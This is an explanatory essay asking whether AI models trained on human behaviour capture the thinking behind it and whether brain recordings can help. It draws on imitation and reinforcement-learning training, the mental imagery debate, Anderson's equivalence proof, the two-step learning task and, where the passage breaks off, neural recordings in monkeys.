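# Can models trained on human behaviour capture the thinking behind it, and can brain data help?

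## Behaviour, process and what AI models are trained on

Most AI models learn from behavioural data, which are records of what people do, such as the sentences they write, the labels they give to photographs and the options they choose in experiments. These records contain very little of the thinking behind the behaviour. That thinking is a process, the sequence of internal steps by which a person gets from a question to an answer.

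If a model matches human behaviour closely enough, does it also acquire the process that produced that behaviour? If not, can brain recordings supply what is missing? In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) argue that models mostly cannot access the thoughts and feelings behind their training data. They call this gap cognitive dark matter, blame it for the uneven abilities of current systems, and propose brain recordings as one way to fill it.

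Doing a task well, predicting human behaviour and using the same process as a human are different achievements, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others. A pocket calculator does arithmetic better than any ten-year-old, but it is useless for predicting which sums the ten-year-old will get wrong. A teacher with a list of the class's usual mistakes might predict those errors quite well without knowing how the child thinks.

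In *Cohabitation*, Harnad retells a classroom example that the psychologist Donald Hebb used to show why what happens inside the head matters. Hebb showed students two digits, say 7 and 2, and pointed out that their response would depend on whether someone had told them earlier, even much earlier, to add, subtract or multiply. The digits are the same in each case, so something in the student has to carry the instruction forward. That something is a latent variable, a quantity that shapes behaviour without appearing in the record of it. Harnad grants that the example is not decisive, because a behaviourist can always count the old instruction as one more input.

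### How the models learn

A language model begins as a network with billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters. During training the network receives a passage of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. A program then compares those probabilities with the token that really came next. The usual score is the negative log-likelihood, averaged over a text of T tokens:

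L(θ) = −(1/T) Σₜ log p_θ(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

θ stands for the parameters and wₜ for the token at position t. If the network gave the true next token a probability of 0.25, the score for that token is 1.39 (using natural logarithms). At a probability of 0.5 the score is 0.69, and at 1 it is 0. The program works out how a tiny change in each parameter would alter the score, moves all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this over the whole dataset. The procedure is the same when an image label or a person's choice replaces the next word, and all of these cases are imitation training.

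On average, the score equals the unpredictability of the human data plus a measure of how far the model's probabilities differ from the true ones. Training can only shrink the second part, which reaches zero when the two sets of probabilities agree. Mineault and colleagues describe the objective the same way, as a model whose samples have the same distribution as the human output. The formula does not include how the network arrives at its probabilities, so two networks with identical outputs get the same score even if they work quite differently inside. The data therefore fit several processes and cannot show which one is real, a problem called underdetermination.

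The leading models of 2026 are trained only partly on human behaviour. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text, over a billion images and over a million hours each of audio and video. Earlier AI models generated some of this material. Anthropic reports that it trained Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on a similar mixture, followed by "substantial post-training", meaning further training after the first, mostly imitative stage.

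Much of the difference comes from reinforcement learning. The model makes an attempt, a grader scores the result, and the training program adjusts the parameters so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the company's reasoning models learn this way to produce a long chain of thought before they answer. The Chinese company DeepSeek published its method in more detail. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an evaluation in which a program extracts the final answer from a marked box and checks it against the correct one by fixed rules. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated) explains that one version, R1-Zero, was trained with rewards of this kind and without human-written examples of reasoning. It earned reward for correct answers and for keeping to a required format. Its reasoning was hard to read and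 mixed languages, so DeepSeek restored stages of imitation when training the finished model.

The share of processor time used for reinforcement learning varies by developer, and few publish it. In the one pipeline that *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) covers, reinforcement learning used about 1.4 million hours of processor time, or 17% of the total, excluding the generation of data in advance.

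Rewarding results makes a model less dependent on human answers, so it can become better than the people whose text it learned from. The fact that training data contain only behaviour is therefore a poor argument against AI's abilities. Rewarding results does much less to settle whether a model captures the thinking behind that behaviour, because a grader that checks only the final answer gives the same reward to a human-like method and a bizarre one. Even R1-Zero started from a model that had already learned from text.

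### What the record leaves out

Mineault and colleagues represent the situation as a simple causal diagram. Brain activity (X) produces the text and other output that developers collect and train models on (Y). It also produces other behaviour (Z), which developers seldom use. When someone types the answer to 58 + 67, Y is "125". Z might include the pause before the first keystroke, a glance back at the 8 and the 7, and a muttered "carry the one". X is the person's neural activity, which developers do not observe.

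In the language of probability, observing Y narrows down the possible X, and observing Z as well can narrow them further:

p(X | Y, Z) ∝ p(Z | X, Y) · p(Y | X) · p(X)

The answer "125" could come from any mental process that produces 125. The person's pause and glance rule out some of those processes, provided they carry information that the answer lacks. A brain recording is an attempt to measure the process itself instead of inferring it.

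The diagram is slightly oversimplified. People write out worked sums, keep diaries and argue with themselves in drafts, so Y contains traces of thinking, and a model trained on the web is trained on many of them. But written working is also behaviour. People compose it for a reader, usually after they have done the thinking, and tend to leave out the dead ends.

### Two machines that add

Two machines could add whole numbers from 0 to 99 in different ways. One stores a table with 100 rows and 100 columns, with a sum in each of its 10,000 cells. Given 58 and 67, it finds the right cell and prints 125. The other adds the way schools teach. It adds 8 and 7 to get 15, writes the 5 and carries the 1, then adds 5, 6 and the carried 1 to get 12, and prints 125.

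The two machines give the same answer for all 10,000 pairs, and there are no other two-digit sums to collect. A model trained only on the printed answers could work like either machine, or in some other way. Telling the machines apart requires another kind of evidence.

One option is to test the machines on new inputs. Given 123 + 456, the column adder moves on to a third column and prints 579, while the table has no row for 123. A machine that fails this test is using a table, but a correct answer does not prove that it carries, because a table with a million entries would cover every pair of numbers below 1,000.

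Pylyshyn's *What is Cognitive Science?* gives an example of how misleading the usual inputs can be. A mysterious box emits single and double electrical pulses. The double normally comes before the single, except after one longer pattern, when the order flips. Anyone could build a simulator that reproduces this, but it would reveal almost nothing about the box, which is sending English words in Morse code. A single pulse is *e*, a double is *i*, the longer pattern is *c*, and the regularity is the spelling rule "i before e except after c". If the box sent German instead, the regularity would disappear, because it comes from English spelling and not from the box's machinery.

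More detailed records of the same behaviour, such as response times, can also help show which process produced it. If carrying takes an extra step, the column adder takes slightly longer for 58 + 67 than for 21 + 34, while a table with equally quick access to every cell takes the same time for both. Pylyshyn asks similar questions about a calculator, such as why it is especially fast at the logarithm of 1. The reason may be that someone stored that answer in advance.

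Psychologists have long timed people in this way. The textbook chapter *Using Functional Analysis to Explain Cognition* describes an experiment from the 1960s in which Saul Sternberg had people memorise a short list and then judge whether a given item was on it. They might search the list in order and stop at a match, or always search to the end. Both strategies give the same answers, so Sternberg could separate them only by timing. If people stop at a match, each extra item on the list should add half as much time to a "yes" as to a "no", because a match turns up halfway through on average. If they always search to the end, each extra item should add the same amount of time to both. Sternberg's times fitted the search to the end.

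Mistakes also give evidence about the process. An adder that drops its carry prints 115 for 58 + 67 and makes the same kind of error on every sum that needs a carry, whereas a lookup table with one damaged cell gets only that pair of numbers wrong. Still, an engineer could make the table imitate the adder's timing by adding a delay for every sum that involves a carry. The psychologist John Anderson proved a general version of this point in 1978.

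The remaining option is to measure inside the machine. One could open the case and look for 10,000 stored sums, or for a part that holds a 1 between columns during 58 + 67 and a 0 during 21 + 34. A stronger test is to force that 1 to 0 and see whether the printed answer drops from 125 to 115. That would show that the machine uses the part, whereas a reading alone could come from a part that plays no role in the answer. Where one measures also matters a great deal. A probe on the wires to the printer picks up 125 in both machines, so it cannot tell them apart. A thermometer on the case might show which sums take more work, but not what the work is.

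The philosophical paper *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* applies this reasoning to people. It argues that research into the mind's procedures has to be done together with research into the brain processes that carry them out. It adds that choosing between rival models requires the states in a model to correlate with identifiable types of brain state. Whether they do has to be tested, since having brain scans doesn't guarantee it.

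### Levels of description, and two kinds of equivalence

In 1982 the neuroscientist David Marr supplied a vocabulary for this, using a cash register as the example. The computational level describes what the device computes and why. A cash register adds because the rules of shopping (buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods does not change the bill) are the rules of addition. The level of representation and algorithm describes how the register represents numbers and what steps it takes. Marr's own example, given in the course notes *Marr's Levels of Analysis*, is adding the least significant digits first and carrying. The level of implementation describes the wires and transistors.

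The two adders compute the same thing, for numbers up to 99, by different algorithms. Either could run on gears or on a chip. (Strictly speaking they differ at the top level too, because the column method defines a sum for all whole numbers and the table only for 10,000 pairs. The three-digit test catches exactly that difference.)

*Using Functional Analysis to Explain Cognition* describes a related distinction that Pylyshyn made. Two systems are *weakly equivalent* if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, and *strongly equivalent* if they also use the same algorithm, built from the same basic operations. The chapter illustrates the difference with ELIZA, a 1960s chat program that fitted people's sentences into templates. Some users were very hard to convince that they were not talking to a person, but its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, had never meant it as a model of understanding.

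Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, make the same point against claims that language models think as people do. If engineers train a model to reproduce human responses, a close match is unsurprising, and many different internal organisations could produce it. They also accept that a complete match of process is out of reach, citing Arturo Rosenblueth and Norbert Wiener's joke that the best model of a cat is another cat, ideally the same one. Researchers can therefore test the claim that a model works as a human does only after they specify a level of description. A model might share a person's strategy for a task but none of the lower-level processes that carry it out.

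### Looking inside a brain

Nobody can open a skull and point to the carry. The available instruments each give a partial view.

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen, which rises in a region after its neurons become active. It measures the whole brain in small cubes called voxels, typically two or three millimetres across, each containing hundreds of thousands of neurons or more. The blood response peaks around five seconds after the neural activity, and most people can add 58 and 67 in less time than that. fMRI is therefore fairly good at locating brain activity but poor at showing the order of mental steps. Pylyshyn had this limitation in mind when he joked that, judging by popular articles, we know where everything in the brain is but not how it thinks.

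Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltages at the scalp and follows changes within milliseconds, but the skull smears the signal, so its source is hard to locate. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the magnetic fields produced by the same kind of activity. The skull distorts these much less, so MEG locates sources better at the same speed, though it detects activity in deep structures poorly and barely registers currents that point straight out towards the scalp. Electrodes in the brain tissue can record single neurons firing, but they reach at most a few thousand of the brain's roughly 86 billion. Human recordings almost always come from patients who needed surgery or epilepsy monitoring, so medical need largely determines where the electrodes go.

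To compare such recordings with an AI model, researchers commonly fit an encoding model. They play a story to someone in a scanner, feed the same story to a network, and note the activity φⱼ(s) of each unit j in one of the network's layers at each moment or stimulus s. For every voxel v they then look for a weighted sum of those activities that predicts the voxel's response:

ŷᵥ(s) = Σⱼ wᵥⱼ φⱼ(s)

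Researchers fit the weights on one part of the recordings, then use them to predict the part they held back. The fit usually minimises the squared error plus a penalty on large weights. They include the penalty because a layer may have thousands of units and a scanning session yields limited data. The score is the correlation r between predicted and measured responses, calculated for each voxel. For fMRI, they also have to allow for the delay in the blood response.

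Even a perfect model would not reach r = 1, because the same clip shown twice does not produce the same reading twice. If each reading is a repeatable signal plus independent noise, and the two repeats correlate at ρ, then a model that predicted the signal exactly would correlate with a single reading at √ρ. This is the noise ceiling. For example, if the repeats correlate at 0.36, the ceiling is 0.6, and a model that scores 0.45 has reached 75% of it. Some papers square the correlations and would report the same result as 56% of the explainable variance, so it helps to check which figure a paper uses.

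A second method, representational similarity analysis, compares the brain with the network without fitting any weights. For every pair of stimuli, researchers measure how different the two patterns of brain activity are, and how different the network's two patterns are. They then correlate the two lists of differences. With a hundred pictures, each list covers 4,950 pairs. "Brain alignment" can refer to a score from either method.

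Da Pelo and colleagues warn that this kind of similarity is a correlation and can arise because the person and the model face the same task with the same structure. For example, if a sensor in the column adder gave a reading that rose with the size of the sum, an encoding model could predict that reading perfectly from the output of the table machine, even though the table machine never carries digits.

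## The mental imagery dispute and the limits of behavioural evidence

In the 1970s psychologists tried to work out, mostly from behaviour, what form a mental image takes. If you ask people how many windows their living room has, most say they picture the room and count. Everyone in the dispute accepted that people have this experience, but they disagreed about whether the representation behind it is laid out like a picture or put together like a description.

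### Rotating shapes in the mind

The best-known evidence was a set of response times. In *Mental Rotation of Three-Dimensional Objects*, Shepard and Metzler (1971) showed eight adults pairs of line drawings, each depicting ten cubes joined into an arm with three right-angled bends. In half the pairs, both drawings showed the same object, rotated by 0° to 180° in steps of 20°. In the other half, one object was a mirror image of the other, so that nobody could answer by spotting a distinctive feature. People pulled one lever for "same" and another for "different", as quickly as they could without making mistakes. Each person judged 1,600 pairs over eight to ten one-hour sessions, and on average 3.2% of the answers were wrong.

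For matching pairs, participants took about 1 second to answer when the objects already lined up and 4 to 6 seconds, depending on the person, when they were 180° apart. Response time rose linearly with the angle, by an average of roughly one second for every 60°. Turning an object in depth took no longer than turning the drawing flat on the page, even though a turn in depth changes the drawing in a much more complicated way. All the participants said they had imagined one object turning until it matched the other.

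The psychologist Stephen Kosslyn found similar effects in other tasks. People take longer to scan between points that are farther apart in an imagined scene, and longer to check a detail of an object they have been told to imagine small. Kosslyn took such results as evidence that images are *depictive*, meaning that each part of an image stands for a part of the object and the distances between those parts reflect distances on the object. Pylyshyn held that the mind stores images in the same form as language, as propositions. These are abstract statements, such as "the short stroke meets the long one at a right angle", that are built by fixed rules and can be true or false.

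The straight line alone does not prove that anything rotates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several rival explanations, including that people compare the objects piece by piece. Marcel Just and Patricia Carpenter tracked people's eyes during a version of the task and proposed an account based on eye movements. Funt (1983) derived the same straight line from the constraints on many simple processors working in parallel.

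### Anderson's proof

John Anderson had earlier defended the propositional side, but in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery* (1978) he argued that behavioural evidence could not settle the dispute. A representation, such as a grid of dots in the head, has no effect on behaviour until some process reads it, changes it and turns the result into a response. Every experiment therefore tests a representation and a process together, and a change in one can make up for a change in the other.

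The proof starts with any model M that has three kinds of process. Encoding, E, turns a stimulus S into an internal representation E(S). Transformation, T, turns one internal representation into the next. Decoding, D, turns the last representation into a response. After n transformations, the response is D(Tⁿ(E(S))).

Suppose a rival theory uses a different kind of representation, with its own encoding E\*. Anderson requires a function f that converts each of M's representations into one of the rival's. The function must be one-to-one, so that states which differ in M also differ in the rival. A machine must be able to compute both f and its inverse, f⁻¹. The two encodings must also correspond, so that E\*(S) = f(E(S)) for every stimulus S. Anderson calls this *preservation of internal distinctions*, and it excludes some rivals. If a picture records an object's exact size and a description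 records only "large", the description has lost information, so the proof doesn't guarantee that the description can mimic the picture.

When the conditions hold, the rival's other two processes can be written down directly:

T\* = f ∘ T ∘ f⁻¹

D\* = D ∘ f⁻¹

T\* converts a representation into M's format, applies M's step and converts the result back. Whenever M moves from state x to T(x), the rival therefore moves from f(x) to f(T(f⁻¹(f(x)))), which is f(T(x)). However long the task takes, the rival's state is always f applied to M's state. At the end, D\*(f(x)) = D(f⁻¹(f(x))) = D(x), so the two models give identical responses.

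The rival model also passes through exactly one state for each state of M, so if corresponding steps take the same time, the response times match too. Anderson noted that some people felt two such closely related models hardly differed, and he agreed.

He worked through an example with tilted letters. The picture model stores an R as a grid of filled and empty squares. It turns the grid by a small angle at each step until the letter is upright, then compares it with a stored R. The descriptive model stores a list of the letter's strokes, their lengths, the angles between them and the direction the whole letter points. Following the recipe for T\* literally would mean drawing a grid from the list, turning it and writing a new list. But only the orientation entries change, so the model can adjust those a little at a time instead. If each model corrects 10° per step, both need 12 steps for a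 letter tilted by 120°.

Kosslyn and James Pomerantz had objected that a description should be especially easy to turn by 180°, since that only requires swapping left with right and up with down, whereas people are slowest at 180°. Anderson answered that a picture need not turn gradually either, since a computer can turn a grid of dots by 180° in as many operations as by 10°. In both models, the theorist has to add the assumption that the turning happens in small steps, and that assumption produces the straight-line increase in response time with angle.

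Behavioural data can still rule out the many models that predict the wrong answers or response times, and an experiment that refutes one model also refutes all its equivalents. But this leaves a family of models rather than a single one. An AI model trained to reproduce both the answers and the response times of Shepard and Metzler's participants could use something like a grid or something like a list, and a perfect fit would not reveal which.

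### The replies

Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, accepted that Anderson had proved a theorem but denied that it supported his conclusions. He alleged five fallacies, including the assumption that an invertible function connects the states of rival theories. Another was that propositional models deserve equal credibility because they can be made to fit the data that support images. Hayes-Roth thought that differences in representation can change performance qualitatively, and that picture-like models seem to be an example.

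The point about the function does limit the theorem, because someone has to show for each pair of theories that a suitable f exists. It is a weaker objection to the letter example, because Anderson had sketched such a function there.

Pylyshyn replied in 1979 that a mimic which converts, computes and converts back needs steps that the original does not, and that those steps should show up in its response times. He called such timing comparisons relative complexity evidence, and regarded them as the main way to choose between computational models that give the same answers.

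Anderson had anticipated the timing objection in his original 1978 paper, and he answered both critics in *Further arguments concerning representations for mental imagery* (1979). In the 1978 paper, he conceded that the roundabout mimic can match M's timing only if its operations run faster. If one of M's steps takes a tenth of a second, the mimic has to complete that step and two conversions in the same time. Anderson argued that nobody knew enough about the brain to rule this out. He added that in practice there is usually a simpler mimic, like the one that just adjusts an angle, which doesn't need the extra speed.

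This seems logically right, but a theorist who may choose the speeds freely can make almost any theory fit the data. Anderson saw this too, and he would count it against a theory with a single propositional code if it had to assume that the code runs faster on shapes than on words. He thought such evidence might eventually show whether the mind uses one code or several, though not what any of them is like.

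A model also can't be ruled out just because it is inefficient, since brains do some things inefficiently too. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* points out that people in Sternberg's memory experiment apparently kept searching their memorised list after finding a match.

### The exception for brain data

Anderson concluded that, "barring decisive physiological data", nobody would be able to establish whether an internal representation is pictorial or propositional. He agreed that watching a brain operate on pictures or on propositions would settle the question, and even imagined finding a picture laid out as a grid on the brain's surface. But he thought such direct evidence was unlikely, and that inferences from indirect brain data were riskier than those from behaviour. For example, evidence that the right hemisphere is better at spatial tasks did not show that it holds pictures,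 because it might equally hold propositions about visible things, or the procedures for working on them.

The brain does contain something like Anderson's grid. Area 17, also called V1 or the primary visual cortex, is the first part of the cortex to process signals from the eyes, and it forms a distorted map of the visual field. Kosslyn (2005) proposes in *Mental Images and the Brain* that imagery uses this map. In his theory, long-term memory stores shapes in a compressed, non-pictorial form, and the brain unpacks them onto the map when someone imagines them. The depictive side was therefore claiming only that imagery includes a picture-like stage.

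Kosslyn's group scanned people while they imagined letters of the alphabet. Imagining tiny letters produced more activity at the back of Area 17, the part that handles the centre of gaze, and imagining large letters produced more activity about two centimetres further forward. Seeing shapes of those sizes would produce roughly the same pattern.

Other laboratories found no activity in Area 17. Kosslyn traced some of these failures to the comparison condition, in which people rested with their eyes closed and "visualized blackness". Doing this also activated Area 17, so subtracting the activity in that condition removed the effect. This did not explain every failure. After reviewing more than 50 studies, Kosslyn and a colleague concluded that early visual areas tend to be active when a task needs fine detail of shape, but not when it needs only spatial relations.

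A stronger test is to disrupt the area. Kosslyn, Pascual-Leone and colleagues (1999), in *The Role of Area 17 in Visual Imagery*, had people close their eyes, imagine sets of stripes and compare properties such as their lengths. Positron emission tomography (PET), which tracked blood flow with a radioactive tracer, showed activity in Area 17. The researchers then disrupted the area before the same task with repetitive transcranial magnetic stimulation, a series of magnetic pulses through the skull. People performed worse than after a sham treatment. The stimulation also impaired their performance when they looked at real stripes, and Kosslyn reports that the two impairments were similar in size.

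Martha Farah and colleagues got a more specific result by testing a patient before and after surgeons removed one occipital lobe, which contains Area 17 on that side of the brain. After the surgery, the patient's mental images were about half as wide but just as tall. Each hemisphere maps one side of the visual field, so this is what we would expect if imagery uses the map.

This is the same kind of evidence as forcing the column adder's carry to 0 and watching the answer change, and it makes it hard to argue that activity in Area 17 is a mere by-product of imagery. It does not settle whether the area holds a picture. Pylyshyn maintained that imagery and vision could share mechanisms without mental images being pictorial, and disrupting an area removes whatever it contributes, in any format. Someone could even explain the narrowed images by supposing that each hemisphere stores descriptions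 of one side of space, much as Anderson explained the older hemisphere data. That explanation looks contrived, and it does not predict the result with the letters, where imagined size determined which part of the map was more active.

Some patients fit the theory less well. *Vividness of visual imagery questionnaire scores* (2022) describes people with damage to the left temporal lobe whose imagery was impaired even though their primary visual cortex was intact. Another patient, with damage to visual areas beyond the primary cortex, saw poorly but could still picture things vividly. Imagery evidently depends on more than the map and may not always need it.

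### People who report no mental images

Roughly 2% to 5% of people have aphantasia, an inability to form visual images at will, according to *Living and learning with a blind mind's eye* (2025). Researchers usually identify it by questionnaire, but some signs do not depend on self-report. *Missing images* (2025) notes that the pupils of people with aphantasia contract less than usual in response to imagery.

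If activity in early visual cortex were the mental image, people with aphantasia should lack that activity. Researchers can test this by decoding, which means using recorded brain activity to infer what a person is seeing, remembering or imagining. *Working memory signals in early visual cortex* (2024) compared strong imagers with weak imagers, some of whom had aphantasia, as they briefly held pictures in memory. The researchers reconstructed the remembered pictures from activity in early visual cortex equally accurately in both groups.

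That task asked people to remember, and they might have done it without trying to imagine anything. In a study published in 2025, Ming Meng and colleagues looked at imagery itself and decoded its content from the primary visual cortex of people with aphantasia. *A Systematic Review of Aphantasia* (2024), which discusses an earlier version of the study, adds that the representation seems to contain less sensory information, or sensory information in a changed form.

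A decoder can find the content of an image in the brain activity of someone who reports having no image. This suggests that activity in the area is not sufficient for the experience. It is weaker evidence about whether the representation is depictive, because a depictive representation could exist without the person being aware of it, and a decoder can succeed with any pattern that differs reliably between images. Successful decoding also does not prove that the person uses the pattern to answer.

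### How far brain data settled the dispute

In *The heterogeneity of mental representation: Ending the imagery debate*, Pearson and Kosslyn (2015) claim that people do not always rely on propositions and can also use depictive representations. The evidence from size, stimulation and surgery makes that the more plausible view for tasks that need fine visual detail. Response times could not have supplied this evidence, but it still falls short of the direct observation that Anderson had in mind.

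The evidence from Area 17 is also least relevant to the task that made the dispute famous, judging whether two block figures match. That task is largely spatial, and scans most often find Area 17 inactive during spatial imagery. *Network-Resolved and Frequency-Specific EEG–fMRI Representational Similarity Analysis of Visual Imagery* (2026) summarises a meta-analysis of 46 scanning experiments that links spatial imagery to a pathway running towards the top of the brain and object imagery to a lower pathway on the left.

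The most useful brain data on mental rotation distinguish between strategies that look the same in behavioural results, but they don't show whether those strategies work on a picture or a description. In one experiment Kosslyn describes, some people imagined twisting an object with their own hands, while others imagined an electric motor turning it. The behavioural results indicated mental rotation in both cases, but only the people who imagined using their hands showed activity in the primary motor cortex.

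## Laboratory tasks in which similar behaviour hid different strategies

People and animals can also use different strategies to make the same choices in simple learning tasks. These differences are easier to study than those in mental imagery because researchers can write each candidate strategy as a short program and calculate what it would do on every trial.

### The two-step task

Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, designed a task to separate two ways of learning from rewards. Model-free learning repeats actions that paid off and drops actions that did not, with no record of how the payoff came about. Psychologists usually link it to habit. Model-based learning uses knowledge of how the task works to predict where each action will lead, which amounts to planning. (The "model" here is the learner's own picture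 of the task.)

On each trial, a participant picks one of two symbols, A or B. Symbol A leads to screen *a* 70% of the time and to screen *b* 30% of the time, while B does the opposite. Each screen offers two more symbols, each with its own chance of paying out money. These chances drift between 25% and 75% during the session, so people have to keep learning, but the 70/30 split stays fixed.

Researchers can tell the strategies apart using trials in which a rare transition ends in a reward. Suppose someone picks A, lands on screen *b*, which rarely follows A, and wins. For simplicity, assume each screen has only one symbol, every value starts at 0.5, and a learner moves a value halfway towards each result (1 for a win, 0 for nothing).

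A habit learner raises the value of A from 0.5 to 0.75 and leaves B at 0.5, so it tends to pick A again. A planner raises the value of screen *b* to 0.75 instead, and then works out what each first choice is worth:

value of A = 0.7 × 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575

value of B = 0.3 × 0.50 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.675

The planner tends to switch to B, which is the better way to get back to screen *b*. The same arithmetic gives the other three cases:

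| What happened after choosing A | Habit learner: A, B | Planner: A, B |
|---|---|---|
| Usual screen, win | 0.75, 0.50: stay | 0.675, 0.575: stay |
| Rare screen, win | 0.75, 0.50: stay | 0.575, 0.675: switch |
| Usual screen, no win | 0.25, 0.50: switch | 0.325, 0.425: switch |
| Rare screen, no win | 0.25, 0.50: switch | 0.425, 0.325: stay |

Both learners choose with some randomness, so a win only changes how likely they are to repeat their first choice. It always makes the habit learner more likely to repeat it. A win has the same effect on the planner after a common transition, but makes the planner less likely to repeat the choice after a rare one.

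Daw and colleagues tested 17 adults on 201 trials each and found signs of both patterns. People were more likely to repeat a first choice that had led to a win, but the effect of winning also depended on whether the transition was rare. The researchers then fitted a hybrid program that calculates both sets of values and mixes them:

value = w × (planner's value) + (1 − w) × (habit learner's value)

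The hybrid fitted the choices better than either strategy alone. The median weight on planning, w, was 0.39, which left 61% for habit. People differed a good deal. The effect of winning was clearly positive in 14 of the 17, and the planner's pattern was positive in 10.

### Learners that pass for planners

A comparison like this can only find the best of the strategies it includes. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, simulated two other strategies that never look ahead from an action to its outcome but still produce the planner's pattern.

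The simpler strategy, called "reward-as-cue", treats the end of one trial as a signal for the next. After a win on screen *a* it picks A, and after a win on *b* it picks B. After a loss on *a* it picks B, and after a loss on *b* it picks A. So if it chose A, landed on *b* and won, it switches to B, as the planner would. It matches the planner in all four rows of the table, yet it consists of only four habits, which an agent can acquire through ordinary model-free learning.

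Reward-as-cue depends only on the last trial, while a planner's values reflect many earlier trials. Researchers can therefore tell the two apart by checking whether a win two or three trials ago still affects the current choice.

The other mimic, "latent-state", also passes that check. It treats one screen as currently good and the other as bad, and keeps a running estimate of which is which. Suppose the good screen pays out 80% of the time and the bad one 20%, and both are equally likely to be the good one at the start. One win on *b* raises the probability that *b* is the good screen to 0.8, and a second win raises it to about 0.94. The program then lowers these figures slightly to allow for the chance that the odds have just swapped. It picks B when *b* is more likely to be the good screen, and A when *a* is. Older wins gradually lose their influence on the estimate, much as they do on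 a planner's values.

Akam and colleagues mostly ran these simulations on a simplified version of the task, with a single option on each screen, transitions split 80/20, and payoffs that swap every 50 trials. They changed the task because an animal would gain nothing from the extra work of planning in the original, where their planner won on 55.7% of trials and their habit learner on 55.8%. In the simplified version, the planner won on 64.9% of trials and the habit learner on 59.4%. The latent-state program did about as well as the planner.

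The simplified version also made ordinary habit learners look like planners in the usual analysis. If a learner strongly prefers A, A is probably the better choice at that point. Good choices lead more often to a win on the screen that usually follows them or a loss on the rare one, the two cases in which a planner would repeat the choice. The learner repeats it too, but only because it already preferred A. Akam and colleagues found that also accounting for whether the choice had been a good one could remove this false signal. *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results* (Feher da Silva and Hare, 2018) likewise showed that fairly small design changes can make purely model-free learners show the planner's pattern.

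The latent-state program only comes close to matching the original, whereas the rivals in Anderson's proof match theirs exactly. When Akam and colleagues generated 100,000 trials from each strategy and fitted every program to each set, the program that had produced the choices always fitted best. But the differences were small, and each person in the original experiment supplied only about 200 trials and may not have followed any of the programs exactly.

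Akam and colleagues doubted that mimicking strategies explain most of the human results, since participants had been told how the task works and had little time to discover shortcuts. They worried more about animal results, because animals often train for months before an experiment. Among other things, they suggested using neural data where behaviour can't separate the strategies.

### What brain scans added

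Daw and colleagues had already scanned their 17 participants with fMRI. They focused on the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain whose activity tracks reward prediction error, the difference between the reward someone gets and the one they expected. On the standard theory, this signal is part of the habit system, so it should not reflect the structure of the task, even in people who plan.

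To test this, the researchers calculated the prediction errors a habit learner would make on each trial, and how far a planner's errors would differ from them. This difference helped to explain the brain activity beyond what the habit learner's errors explained, which it should not have done if the signal came purely from habit learning. It also explained more in people whose choices looked more planned. The estimate of planning from people's choices accounted for about 28% of the variation between people in the brain measure.

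The brain analysis took its two candidates, habit and planning, from the same pair of programs that the researchers had fitted to the choices. It therefore gave less independent support for a mixture of the two than it seemed to, because it could compare habit with planning but could not show that both were the wrong description. Daw and colleagues also found their result puzzling, since a planner of this kind has no use for such prediction errors. They added that blood-oxygen signals in the striatum probably combine several sources, so the planning part might not come from dopamine.

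Later work first challenged how the behaviour had been interpreted. In a post about their research, *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?*, Feher da Silva and Hare recall that their participants' choices fitted neither habit nor planning. They eventually concluded that people had misunderstood the task, so they replaced its abstract symbols and probabilities with a story in which causes had visible effects. In *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task* (2020), they report that with better instructions people mostly planned, with little or no sign of simple model-free learning.

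Their explanation is that a planner with a mistaken picture of the task can look partly habitual. For example, someone who believes that symbol A is itself lucky will reason after a win that its luck is holding and pick it again, whichever screen came in between. The choice comes from a model of the task, but the standard analysis counts it as habit. The 39% planning weight might therefore partly measure how well people understood the instructions.

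That explanation has not settled the question. Other researchers gave the improved instructions to 59 people and again found a mixture of the two kinds of control, even after excluding everyone who failed a question about the task. Held, Lesage and colleagues still use the distinction in *When models matter* (2025), which tests whether people adjust their strategy to the demands of the environment.

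Feher da Silva, Hare and colleagues then returned to the brain data in *Rethinking model-based and model-free influences on mental effort and striatal prediction errors* (2023). They identified flaws in earlier reports that the ventral striatum carries a mix of model-based and model-free signals, and found no evidence of model-free prediction errors there using analyses they considered more suitable. They also found that instructions that helped people plan more correctly reduced mental effort, which casts doubt on the common view that people fall back on habit because planning is hard work.

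The brain scans did not establish which strategy people used. Better instructions changed people's behaviour, and a different analysis changed the conclusion about the brain. Finding the right candidate strategies may matter as much as collecting more data. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses activity inside language models to suggest refinements to the classical programs. The task has also been used to test Centaur, a language model trained on ten million human choices.

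### Two monkeys with the same accuracy

Brain recordings did more to reveal a hidden strategy in *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* (Fascianelli, Battista and colleagues, 2024). Two male rhesus monkeys had learned to look at a target on the left or right of a screen, either staying with the target they chose last time or shifting to the other one, depending on a cue. The cue to stay was a vertical grey rectangle or a yellow square, and the cue to shift was a horizontal grey rectangle or a purple square.

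A monkey could answer correctly either by learning what each of the four pictures requires or by sorting them into "stay" and "shift" and applying the rule. The monkeys showed no detectable difference in accuracy (p = 0.93).

The researchers had recorded 289 neurons in one monkey and 262 in the other, all in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, an area near the front of the brain that is involved in following rules. They kept the neurons with enough correct trials in every condition, which left 205 in the first monkey and 188 in the second. They then examined *representational geometry*, meaning how far apart the patterns of neural activity for different conditions are. Each pattern can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron, where each neuron's firing rate is one coordinate.

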